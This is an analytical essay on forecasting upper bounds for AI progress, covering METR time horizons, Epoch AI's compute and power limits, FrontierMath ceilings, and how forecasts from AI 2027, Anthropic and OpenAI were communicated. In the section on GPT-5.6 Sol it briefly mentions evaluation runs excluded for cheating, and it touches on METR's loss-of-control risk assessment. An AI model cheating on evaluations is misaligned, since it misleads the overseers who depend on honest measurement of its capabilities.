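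METR replaced its task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, which complicates the comparison. The change raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR gave no new figure for Codex-Max in that release, but if that model's estimate had risen by similar amounts, the equivalent ceiling on the new tasks would be between 15 and 21 hours. In that case, OpenAI's models were even further below the ceiling than they appear from the raw numbers.

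The August bound also held. On the new tasks, o3 reached about 2 hours and GPT-5 reached 3 hours 34 minutes. Another increase by the same factor would reach 6 hours 18 minutes, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both within that limit.

These results support the method less than they appear to. Most of the margin in METR's ceiling covered the chance that its sample of tasks had given Codex-Max too low a score. If it had, later models' scores would probably have been too low as well, because they took many of the same tasks, and METR would not have seen the error. A ceiling of about 7 hours, plus an allowance for jumps between releases, would have been enough for the next score on the same tasks. The wider bound was for OpenAI's true capability, which nobody observed directly.

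METR also meant the bound to cover OpenAI's unreleased models, and whether it held for those is unclear. Metavert reports that METR studied the companies' internal models in February and March and judged that the best likely had horizons of 16 hours or more. Those may have been Anthropic's models rather than OpenAI's, since Anthropic was about to release Mythos Preview. On June 26, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours under METR's standard scoring, just inside the ceiling, but the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. By METR's 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a similar model in late April.

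The bound applied only to OpenAI's models. A reader who forgot this would have thought it failed, because Mythos Preview's central estimate was between 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours. Opus 4.6 also briefly seemed to have passed 13 hours 25 minutes. METR first put it at about 14.5 hours, then lowered that to 12 in March after correcting a statistical mistake. A bound for the whole field would have started from a stronger model than Codex-Max and been much higher.

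### Why a test with few long tasks gives no reliable upper limit

To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. The many short tasks keep the estimate from falling too low, and failures on long tasks keep it from rising too high. Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to keep its estimate from rising too high. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

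Time Horizon 1.1 has about 80 families of tasks, but only five tasks that take a human 16 hours or more and none over 30 hours. Suppose these five belong to different families, and a model solves three of them and fails two. The chance that a bootstrap resample of the families leaves out both failures is (78/80)^80, or about 13%. In those resamples the model solves all the longest tasks, and the fitted horizon can be very high. Since 13% is more than 2.5%, these resamples largely determine the 97.5th percentile. The upper limit then depends more on how few long tasks there are than on the model.

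The task set used to measure a model can change the ceiling a lot, as Claude Opus 4.5 shows. On the older set, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval that went up to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Time Horizon 1.1 doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, and the model's upper limit fell to about 12 hours. The old limit gives a ceiling of about 41 hours and the new one about 25 when both are projected to the end of April at the long-run rate, with METR's 60-day shift.

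Some critics think the test is too noisy even for comparing models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Overlap is a poor way to judge whether the models differ, because they took the same tasks and share much of the error. METR agrees that comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the separate intervals suggest, and says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record. The shared error doesn't help a forecaster set a ceiling, because that requires the level itself rather than the difference between two models.

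A breach of the 13-hour-25-minute ceiling might also have been hard to detect with the older test. METR estimated that a hypothetical agent matching the best result any model had achieved on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven apparently faulty tasks. A better model could have scored higher, but the ceiling was near the limit of what METR had shown the test could measure. By February, METR considered even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated.

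The intervals leave out other errors, most of which raise the estimates for the best models. METR tried several other reasonable curves on recent models and got 50% horizons up to 35% lower. When it left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. The longest tasks are also probably shorter than METR's estimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and correcting for this might lower the best horizons by another 30%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

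Overestimating progress is the safer error for an upper bound, but it can make the bound too high to show that the risk is low.

### How METR bounds progress now

By June 2026, the November 2025 method would have been useless for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under standard scoring, the upper end of the model's interval was 40 hours. Six months of growth at a 131-day doubling time, plus the 60-day shift, raises that to about 145 hours. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, the upper end was 11,400 hours, and the same calculation gives about 41,000 hours, or some twenty years of full-time work. METR had argued that 20 hours was safe, but it had no such argument for 145 hours.

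METR set no new ceiling in that report. It used OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and so would not fully automate AI research. In November, METR had measured a model to check that the trend still held. In June, it relied partly on the trend to estimate Sol's capability, which is a sensible fallback but is less likely to reveal a break in the trend.

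Since then METR has put more weight on what happens inside companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence on whether their AI is misaligned, whether it could do serious harm without being caught, and how much it is speeding up their own progress. METR's autumn study of Anthropic measured the company's pace with a benchmark index instead of time horizons. Evidence of this kind could show a trend break early, whereas the 2025 method relied on the assumption that the trend would not break.

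METR has not yet produced a number to replace the 13 hours. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because it had changed its mind several times during the study. Earlier in the year, one METR staff member guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that METR could write the tasks to measure this.

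## Bounds built from limits and bottlenecks

A forecaster can also set an upper bound using the inputs that AI progress needs, such as electricity, chips and training data. She estimates how much of each a company could get by the forecast date, works out the largest model it could train, and judges how capable that model could be. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so this method is most attractive for forecasts several years ahead, where extrapolating a trend is least reliable.

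### From electricity to capability

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For electricity, the calculation is:

largest run = power available × share that one run can use × FLOP per unit of energy × length of the run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) started from the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew about 27 megawatts for 72 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected that by 2030 chips would do four times as much computation per unit of energy, that lower-precision arithmetic would double this, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would draw only about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). All US data centres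 were using about 20 GW at the time.

A cap on power implies a cap on training compute only if the forecaster is right about the hardware's energy efficiency and the length of the training run. To infer a cap on capability, the forecaster must also assume that a given amount of training compute can produce only so capable a model, and that developers have no other way to make AI more capable.

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 is a counterexample to both. It did far better on maths and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training method that did not take much more training compute. The method also let o1 use more compute when answering a question, which a limit on training runs doesn't cover. A forecaster would have set her ceiling too low if she had assumed that GPT-4o's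 relation between compute and capability would continue, even if she had known exactly how much compute OpenAI would have.

Developers can also replace a scarce input with a more plentiful one. If one region lacks power, they can spread a training run across several, or train for longer. If they run out of human writing, they can have models generate training data. Epoch speculated that this might double the compute needed, a large increase that would still leave room to scale.

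All these errors make a ceiling too low. Weak investment or tight regulation would instead leave AI further below the ceiling.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In 2024, Epoch asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
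| Power, spread across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million equivalents of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how many batches of data a model can train on in a nine-month run. The model processes the batches one after another, and each takes a minimum time however many chips the company has.

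Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would run short first, then chips.

Epoch thought companies could probably reach its headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, so larger runs might be feasible too. The upper ends of the ranges, which appear to be roughly 90th percentiles, give the ceiling. Since a run has to satisfy every constraint at once, the 90th percentile for the largest run can't be higher than the lowest of these upper ends, which is 2 × 10³⁰, for power. As an upper bound, the headline figure could therefore be too low by as much as a factor of ten.

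The power estimate is also very sensitive to the assumed growth in data centre capacity. In Epoch's central case, US capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and other uses take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The leading company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 GW. Because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, a small change in growth changes it a lot. AI would have about 60 GW if capacity grew 20% a year, but only about 11 GW if it grew 10%.

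The estimated limit from data has an even wider range, partly because training compute grows with the square of the data. This follows from the usual rule that a model twice as large should train on twice as much data. A 50-fold uncertainty about the amount of data therefore becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute.

Later estimates have mostly supported the study. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. However, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that AI power use is split about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If the leading company could use only a third of its power for one run, the 8 GW in the central case would fall to about 3 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. According to the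 report, the most credible reasons for a deviation are shortages of chips or energy, changes in investor sentiment or regulation, and the automation of AI research.

The chip forecast has also done well so far. Epoch assumed that production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which collects its updates, puts actual growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. The record for the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year.

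Both figures are below four, so to keep up the old pace, developers would have to train for longer or use a growing share of the world's chips. They have some room, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI compute in 2025. But if their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it by about 2028.

Chip counts can also understate what companies get from their chips. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling on agents' work based only on growth in computing power would have been more than 40% too low by the end of that year.

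### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

Some input arguments put an upper bound on how fast AI can improve, but not on how capable it can become. The best-known recent one concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the methods that work. Developers used RL to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) argued that RL compute could not keep growing at its early pace. OpenAI's o3 probably used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. That was possible because RL had started small. DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ in total. Growing tenfold every four months, RL compute would close that gap in about nine months. It could then grow only as fast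 as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase would take 20 months.

Epoch was less sure that capability would slow too. Developers might run out of suitable problems even sooner. But if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains, progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord argued that RL compute has to be scaled up far more than inference compute to produce the same gain. In OpenAI's charts, using 100 times as much inference compute typically raised a model's score on a maths competition from 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from RL took about 10,000 times as much RL compute. At this rate, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

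That was still good value while RL made up a tiny part of the total training cost. Each row of this table represents a tenfold increase in RL compute, and Ord estimates that each increase yields roughly the same gain.

| RL compute, relative to the rest of training | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
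| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached 100% in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL before it became too expensive. The logic of the table is sound, but the exchange rate is less certain because it comes mostly from one company's results, many of them on competition maths. It would also change if developers found more efficient ways to do RL.

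An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, based a forecast on the same idea. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The author's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. The fast period would still have a lasting effect, because two years of doubling every three and a half months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven. The author also allowed that progress might speed up instead if AI became useful enough in AI research.

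Growth showed no sign of slowing in the next few months. In the METR figures given earlier, the best horizon doubled about every two and a half months between November 2025 and April 2026. Commenters on the post reasonably objected to figures like these. They said the 80% horizon grew rapidly up to o3 and then returned to its earlier slope, with Claude Opus 4.6 close to the trend line. If they are right, noise has exaggerated the recent growth in the 50% horizon.

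METR's older tasks then became too easy to show whether progress had slowed. Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since October 2025, which is evidence against a slowdown, at least at that company. The forecast for 2027 could still come true.

Fast progress in 2026 is compatible with Ord's cost argument, because he had left room for another large increase in RL and expected inference to keep growing. But it counts against concluding that AI progress will slow because RL will get expensive, since companies had other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, credits the company's September 2026 model to work on both RL and pre-training, the stage before it.

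### Repeated attempts at FrontierMath

Another kind of limit comes from testing existing models many times. A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth attempt, and the next model may solve it reliably. The share of problems that at least one model has ever solved is therefore a rough guide to what is within reach. If that share levels off as attempts increase, the level it reaches is a ceiling for those models.

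Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated a limit on how much of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of several hundred very hard maths problems, GPT-5 could solve. It covered only the original version of Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate level to problems for advanced graduate students, and left out Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics. The best score on a single run was 29%. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before: 5.4 percentage points, then 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.5. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however many runs it had.

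Across all of Epoch's runs of all models, 165 of the 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least once. Epoch estimated that further attempts might add 1 percentage point from GPT-5, 6 from ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, 6 from everything else, for a total of 70%. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were sound but out of reach.

The bound depends heavily on the extrapolation for ChatGPT Agent. The agent's gains from successive doublings were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Epoch assumed each further gain would be about one point smaller than the last, which left gains of 3, 2 and 1 points, or 6 in total. The four gains fit equally well if each is about 83% of the one before, which would leave about 20 points. Epoch noted that it couldn't rule out slow growth without a cap. It also pointed out that a solvable problem can look impossible. For example,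 if a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success.

Scores in 2026 went far above 70%, but mostly on a different version of the benchmark.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | Not given | 97.6% |

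Only the 50% score reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* is directly comparable with the October estimate. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions listed 52% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Both scores are below the 57% of problems that models had already collectively solved, so even newer models stayed below the ceiling on the original problems. Epoch had projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026.

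The benchmark was probably holding the scores down. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the final figure at 42%. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, including the public ones, Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5. If nobody could get credit on a faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57% on the original version, the same share that AI had already solved. The match must be partly coincidence, because models can sometimes guess what a flawed problem was meant to ask, and they had surely not solved every sound one. But this many faulty problems would make scores level off near 57%, and Epoch's 10% allowance for errors was much too small.

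Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version and ranked in a similar order. The rise from 50% to 87% therefore reflects both better AI and corrections to the problems. The October estimate didn't cover Tier 4, so scores on that tier can't test it.

Results on Tier 4 show how quickly new models solve problems that earlier ones could not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that before GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 original problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, along with 4 that no model had solved before. By March, models had solved 20 in total. Earlier successes were a good guide to what the next model would solve, but they stopped being an upper bound within one release.

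### Why high percentiles don't multiply

Most input arguments combine several uncertain quantities, and setting each one high to get a cautious ceiling usually produces one that is far too high. Suppose a forecaster estimates total training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of a training run. She expects each to double by the forecast date, and gives each a one-in-ten chance of at least quadrupling. Her median for total compute is an 8-fold increase, but multiplying the three 90th percentiles gives a 64-fold increase.

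If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three at least quadruple is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Compute could also grow more than 64-fold if one input grew far more than fourfold and the others grew less. If each input's growth, counted in doublings, follows a normal curve, the total chance of exceeding 64-fold is still only 1.3%, and the true 90th percentile for compute growth is about 27-fold.

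Forecasters usually find this figure by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its distribution and multiplies the values. It repeats this thousands of times, and the figure is the 90th percentile of the results. The method also works when the distributions are lopsided or the formula is more complicated than a product.

Inputs to AI are rarely independent. For example, a company that builds more data centres also buys more chips. When inputs tend to be high together, a bound that combines a high value for each one is less extreme.

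| Correlation between each pair of inputs | True 90th percentile | Chance of more than 64-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27-fold | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 44-fold | 5.8% |
| 1 (always rise together) | 64-fold | 10% |

A simulation can include these links, but someone has to estimate them. In its 2024 study, Epoch guessed the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of each input and set a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production. It set a correlation of −0.7 between chip efficiency and the length of training runs, because companies may train for longer if chips improve slowly. A negative correlation narrows the range of results, since a low value of one input tends to offset a high value of the other.

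The same problem arises when a forecaster adds up waiting times. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) split part of the path to a superhuman AI coder into seven gaps and estimated how long each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years, and his 10th percentiles to about six months. If the gaps were independent, all seven would fall at or below their 10th percentiles only once in ten million cases. But an advance that closes one gap quickly could well help with the others, so they made the gaps positively correlated in their simulation. This makes a very early arrival much more likely than it would be if the gaps were independent.

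## How upper bounds are stated to the public and misread

Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate was part of the research behind AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Most people who heard about the scenario saw the year in its title but not the probability distributions behind it, and several newspapers treated that year as the group's prediction. Dates that Anthropic and OpenAI gave for advanced AI also came to sound more certain as other people repeated them, and Anthropic itself contributed to this.

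### AI 2027

In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. Coding agents then become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI overtakes humans around the middle of 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

The scenario's 2027 timeline was faster than its authors' central predictions. Kokotajlo, who led the project, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2031. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They left the story in 2027 because that was still the year he thought most likely and changing it would have been annoying.

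The mode of an arrival date often comes before the median, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but could take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 38% over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is the end of 2028, so a story in which the milestone arrives in 2027 is faster than her median forecast. Few people would call that story a ceiling on progress, though, because she gives a 32% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives before 2027.

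Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast. He added that the team didn't rule out even faster progress. The figure must have been approximate, because the authors disagreed, and the scenario was much closer to the middle of Kokotajlo's distribution than to the middle of Lifland's.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its dates. The following month, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed errors in the coverage. According to the group, The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that it had been confident that AI would reach some major milestone in 2027. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Mirror mistook the dates on the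 new model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

The same four newspapers compared the old mode with a different kind of number, the date the new model produced when every input was set to its median. That date can differ a lot from the median of many simulated runs. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

Comparing a forecaster's old mode with her new median can suggest a delay even if her forecast hasn't changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move, from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from his old mode, the middle of 2027, gives about three and a half years. The extra year is the gap between his mode and his median in April 2025. Anyone who also mistook Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's would have found a delay of seven and a half years, because Lifland's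 new median was January 2035. Lifland's own median had moved by only about three and a half years.

Critics reply that naming the scenario AI 2027 encouraged these readings. This is a fair criticism of how the mode and the median were presented. The group conceded that the comparison was tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so journalists had less excuse for implying that the authors were confident.

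The title also did not reflect a one-year move in Kokotajlo's median before publication, because it was based on his mode, which had not changed. A mode can stay the same while a lot of probability shifts to later years, so it is a poor measure of whether a forecaster has changed their mind.

### Anthropic's early-2027 date

Anthropic first gave its date as the earliest that powerful AI might arrive. In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. The full headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* included both the early date and the possibility of a longer wait.

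Amodei's definition of powerful AI is demanding. The model has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and better than the most capable humans at anything a person can do remotely. It has to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its developer must be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

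In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had made a much weaker claim. The web page replaced "could" with "expect", dropped "as soon as", and narrowed 2027 to early 2027, all before any journalist had reported the forecast.

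The submission also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Redwood Research took this to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then. That is compatible with either a 50% or a 25% chance by early 2027, so it doesn't settle what Anthropic meant. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view.

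Amodei's later versions have more hedges and a later window. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further out. A few paragraphs later, he assumed "a decent chance" that it would come in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. Near the start, he warned that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to reconcile with a very strong chance.

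News organisations reported this one essay as several different forecasts. Semafor wrote that powerful AI "could be two years away". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei's "strong belief" that the world would face it within a year or two. Fortune (2026) said he had predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years, while another Fortune article published the same day kept the hedge, saying such systems "may materialize" that soon. Each wording had rough support in some passage of the essay, but someone who read only one of the articles might have inferred a probability anywhere from 20% to 90%.

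Amodei was more specific in an interview a few weeks later. SmarterX reports that his hunch was one to three years and that he gave a 90% chance within ten years. In the same interview, published by Patel as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he judged that AI had progressed about as he had expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a good record for a forecast made many years ahead, but the same margin of error is as long as a forecast of one to two years.

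By June, Amodei had made the claim conditional in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thought powerful AI likely if AI's scaling laws, the regular gains that come from more computing power, continued "for only a year or two longer". This puts the start of the window in mid-2027, after the "early 2027" on Anthropic's web page. The forecast also depends mostly on the gains continuing, and the sentence gives no probability for that. Someone who doubts that powerful AI will arrive by 2028 probably doubts that the gains will continue at the same rate, or that another two years of them would be enough.

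### Greenblatt's test

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research article on Anthropic's forecast, tried to turn the March 2025 wording into something that could fail. He inferred three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with little or no human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do nearly all the scientific research that people could do remotely at any one company, in most fields
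- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

He proposed to count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027. He thought "early 2027" most naturally meant the first four months of the year, and gave Anthropic two extra months. He also assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. The first test is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies, because those companies will automate their own research as soon as they can, whereas AI might be able to do most office work well before most offices use it. The prediction could also come true in secret, since Anthropic never claimed that it or anyone else would release such a system by then.

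Greenblatt based his own estimate of about 6% mainly on trends. At METR's long-run pace, he expected AI to reach a 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, and he guessed that horizons on real engineering work inside AI companies were about half as long. He also expected full automation to require many less common skills that most ordinary tasks don't need. Even if AI had fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%.

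His best argument against his own forecast was that eighteen months before he wrote, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, so any trend line was short and another year of such progress might exceed it. This argument has held up fairly well. Claude Mythos Preview's 17-hour result, though uncertain, came in spring 2026, more than half a year earlier than he had extrapolated.

Progress has been too slow for Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt wrote that he would raise his estimate to about 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually finishing tasks that took people several weeks. OpenAI's results from that summer and autumn, on tasks lasting hours, fell far short of this. By his rule, a reader in mid-2026 should have put the chance between 6% and 15%. Greenblatt also wrote that if the outcome fell between his forecast and Anthropic's,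 he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and Anthropic should probably expect it later.

In December 2026 the prediction is not yet false, because its window stays open until spring or, on Greenblatt's generous reading, the end of June. AI already meets part of the definition, since it proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, one of Amodei's examples. But people still set the research priorities at OpenAI and often have to redirect its agents. Even forecasters who expect very fast progress mostly give later dates. Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, expects broadly superhuman AI at about the end of 2027, according to People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027*, though he stressed that this was a personal forecast. The version worded "we expect" will most likely turn out wrong, but almost no outcome could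 have disproved the version worded "could emerge as soon as".

A miss could still be small. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, Anthropic's web page will have been wrong by less than a year, while the medians for AGI that Kokotajlo and Lifland held in January 2026 will have been wrong by three and seven years. Companies might now also hold AI back deliberately. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was advancing so fast that developers must slow down. The March 2025 statement made no exception for a slowdown, so if one caused a miss, people would argue over whether the miss counted.

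### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced its target dates for automated AI researchers in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the dates as internal goals and warned that the company "may be quite wrong about them".

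The hedges disappeared within hours. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, was more careful in the text than in the headline, and described OpenAI as "tracking toward" the goals. A goal also differs from a forecast. A company may choose a goal it expects to miss, because an ambitious date makes people work faster, or one it is sure to reach, because success makes good publicity, and the word "plausible" doesn't show which kind of goal it is.

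On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that, under human direction, "can carry out well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Altman's sentence in October 2025 had not included such a definition.

Much of the published evidence was about how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began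 in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power.

Other evidence was more relevant. Researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. An AI classifier rated agents as succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

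OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, which allows a rough check of "a few days". The odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, fell by a little over a third when task length doubled. Three working days is 24 hours, two doublings beyond the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group. If the odds keep falling at the same rate, agents would succeed on about 18% of three-day tasks. The original goal didn't specify a success rate. OpenAI's claim is probably true if "can carry out" means "sometimes does", and probably false if it means "usually does".

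Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The size of this problem depends on how likely OpenAI was to declare success anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the system deserves the name. She believes OpenAI would declare success 95% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After the announcement, she should be only 61% sure:

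0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

If an outside judge had the same 95% chance of recognising a real success but only a 5% chance of passing a failure, a pass from that judge would make her 95% sure. An admission of failure from OpenAI would have lowered her estimate to 11%. When a company judges its own target, an admission of failure is much more informative than a claim of success.

The announcement was still useful, because outsiders learned things that only OpenAI could measure, including some that were unflattering to the company. OpenAI acknowledged that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its usage figures. Fortune and Engadget both clearly attributed the claim of success to OpenAI. But the result is very little help in judging Altman's forecast, because "plausible" could have meant a 30% chance, which would make reaching the goal a mild surprise, or a 90% chance, which would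 make it what he expected.

Gear Live suggested watching whether better models start arriving faster. That would be a better guide to the pace of research, but we couldn't tell from it whether agents caused the change, since more computing power could have the same effect. OpenAI has until March 2028 to reach its second goal, an automated AI researcher, so there is time to agree on a test and an outside judge before anyone knows the result.

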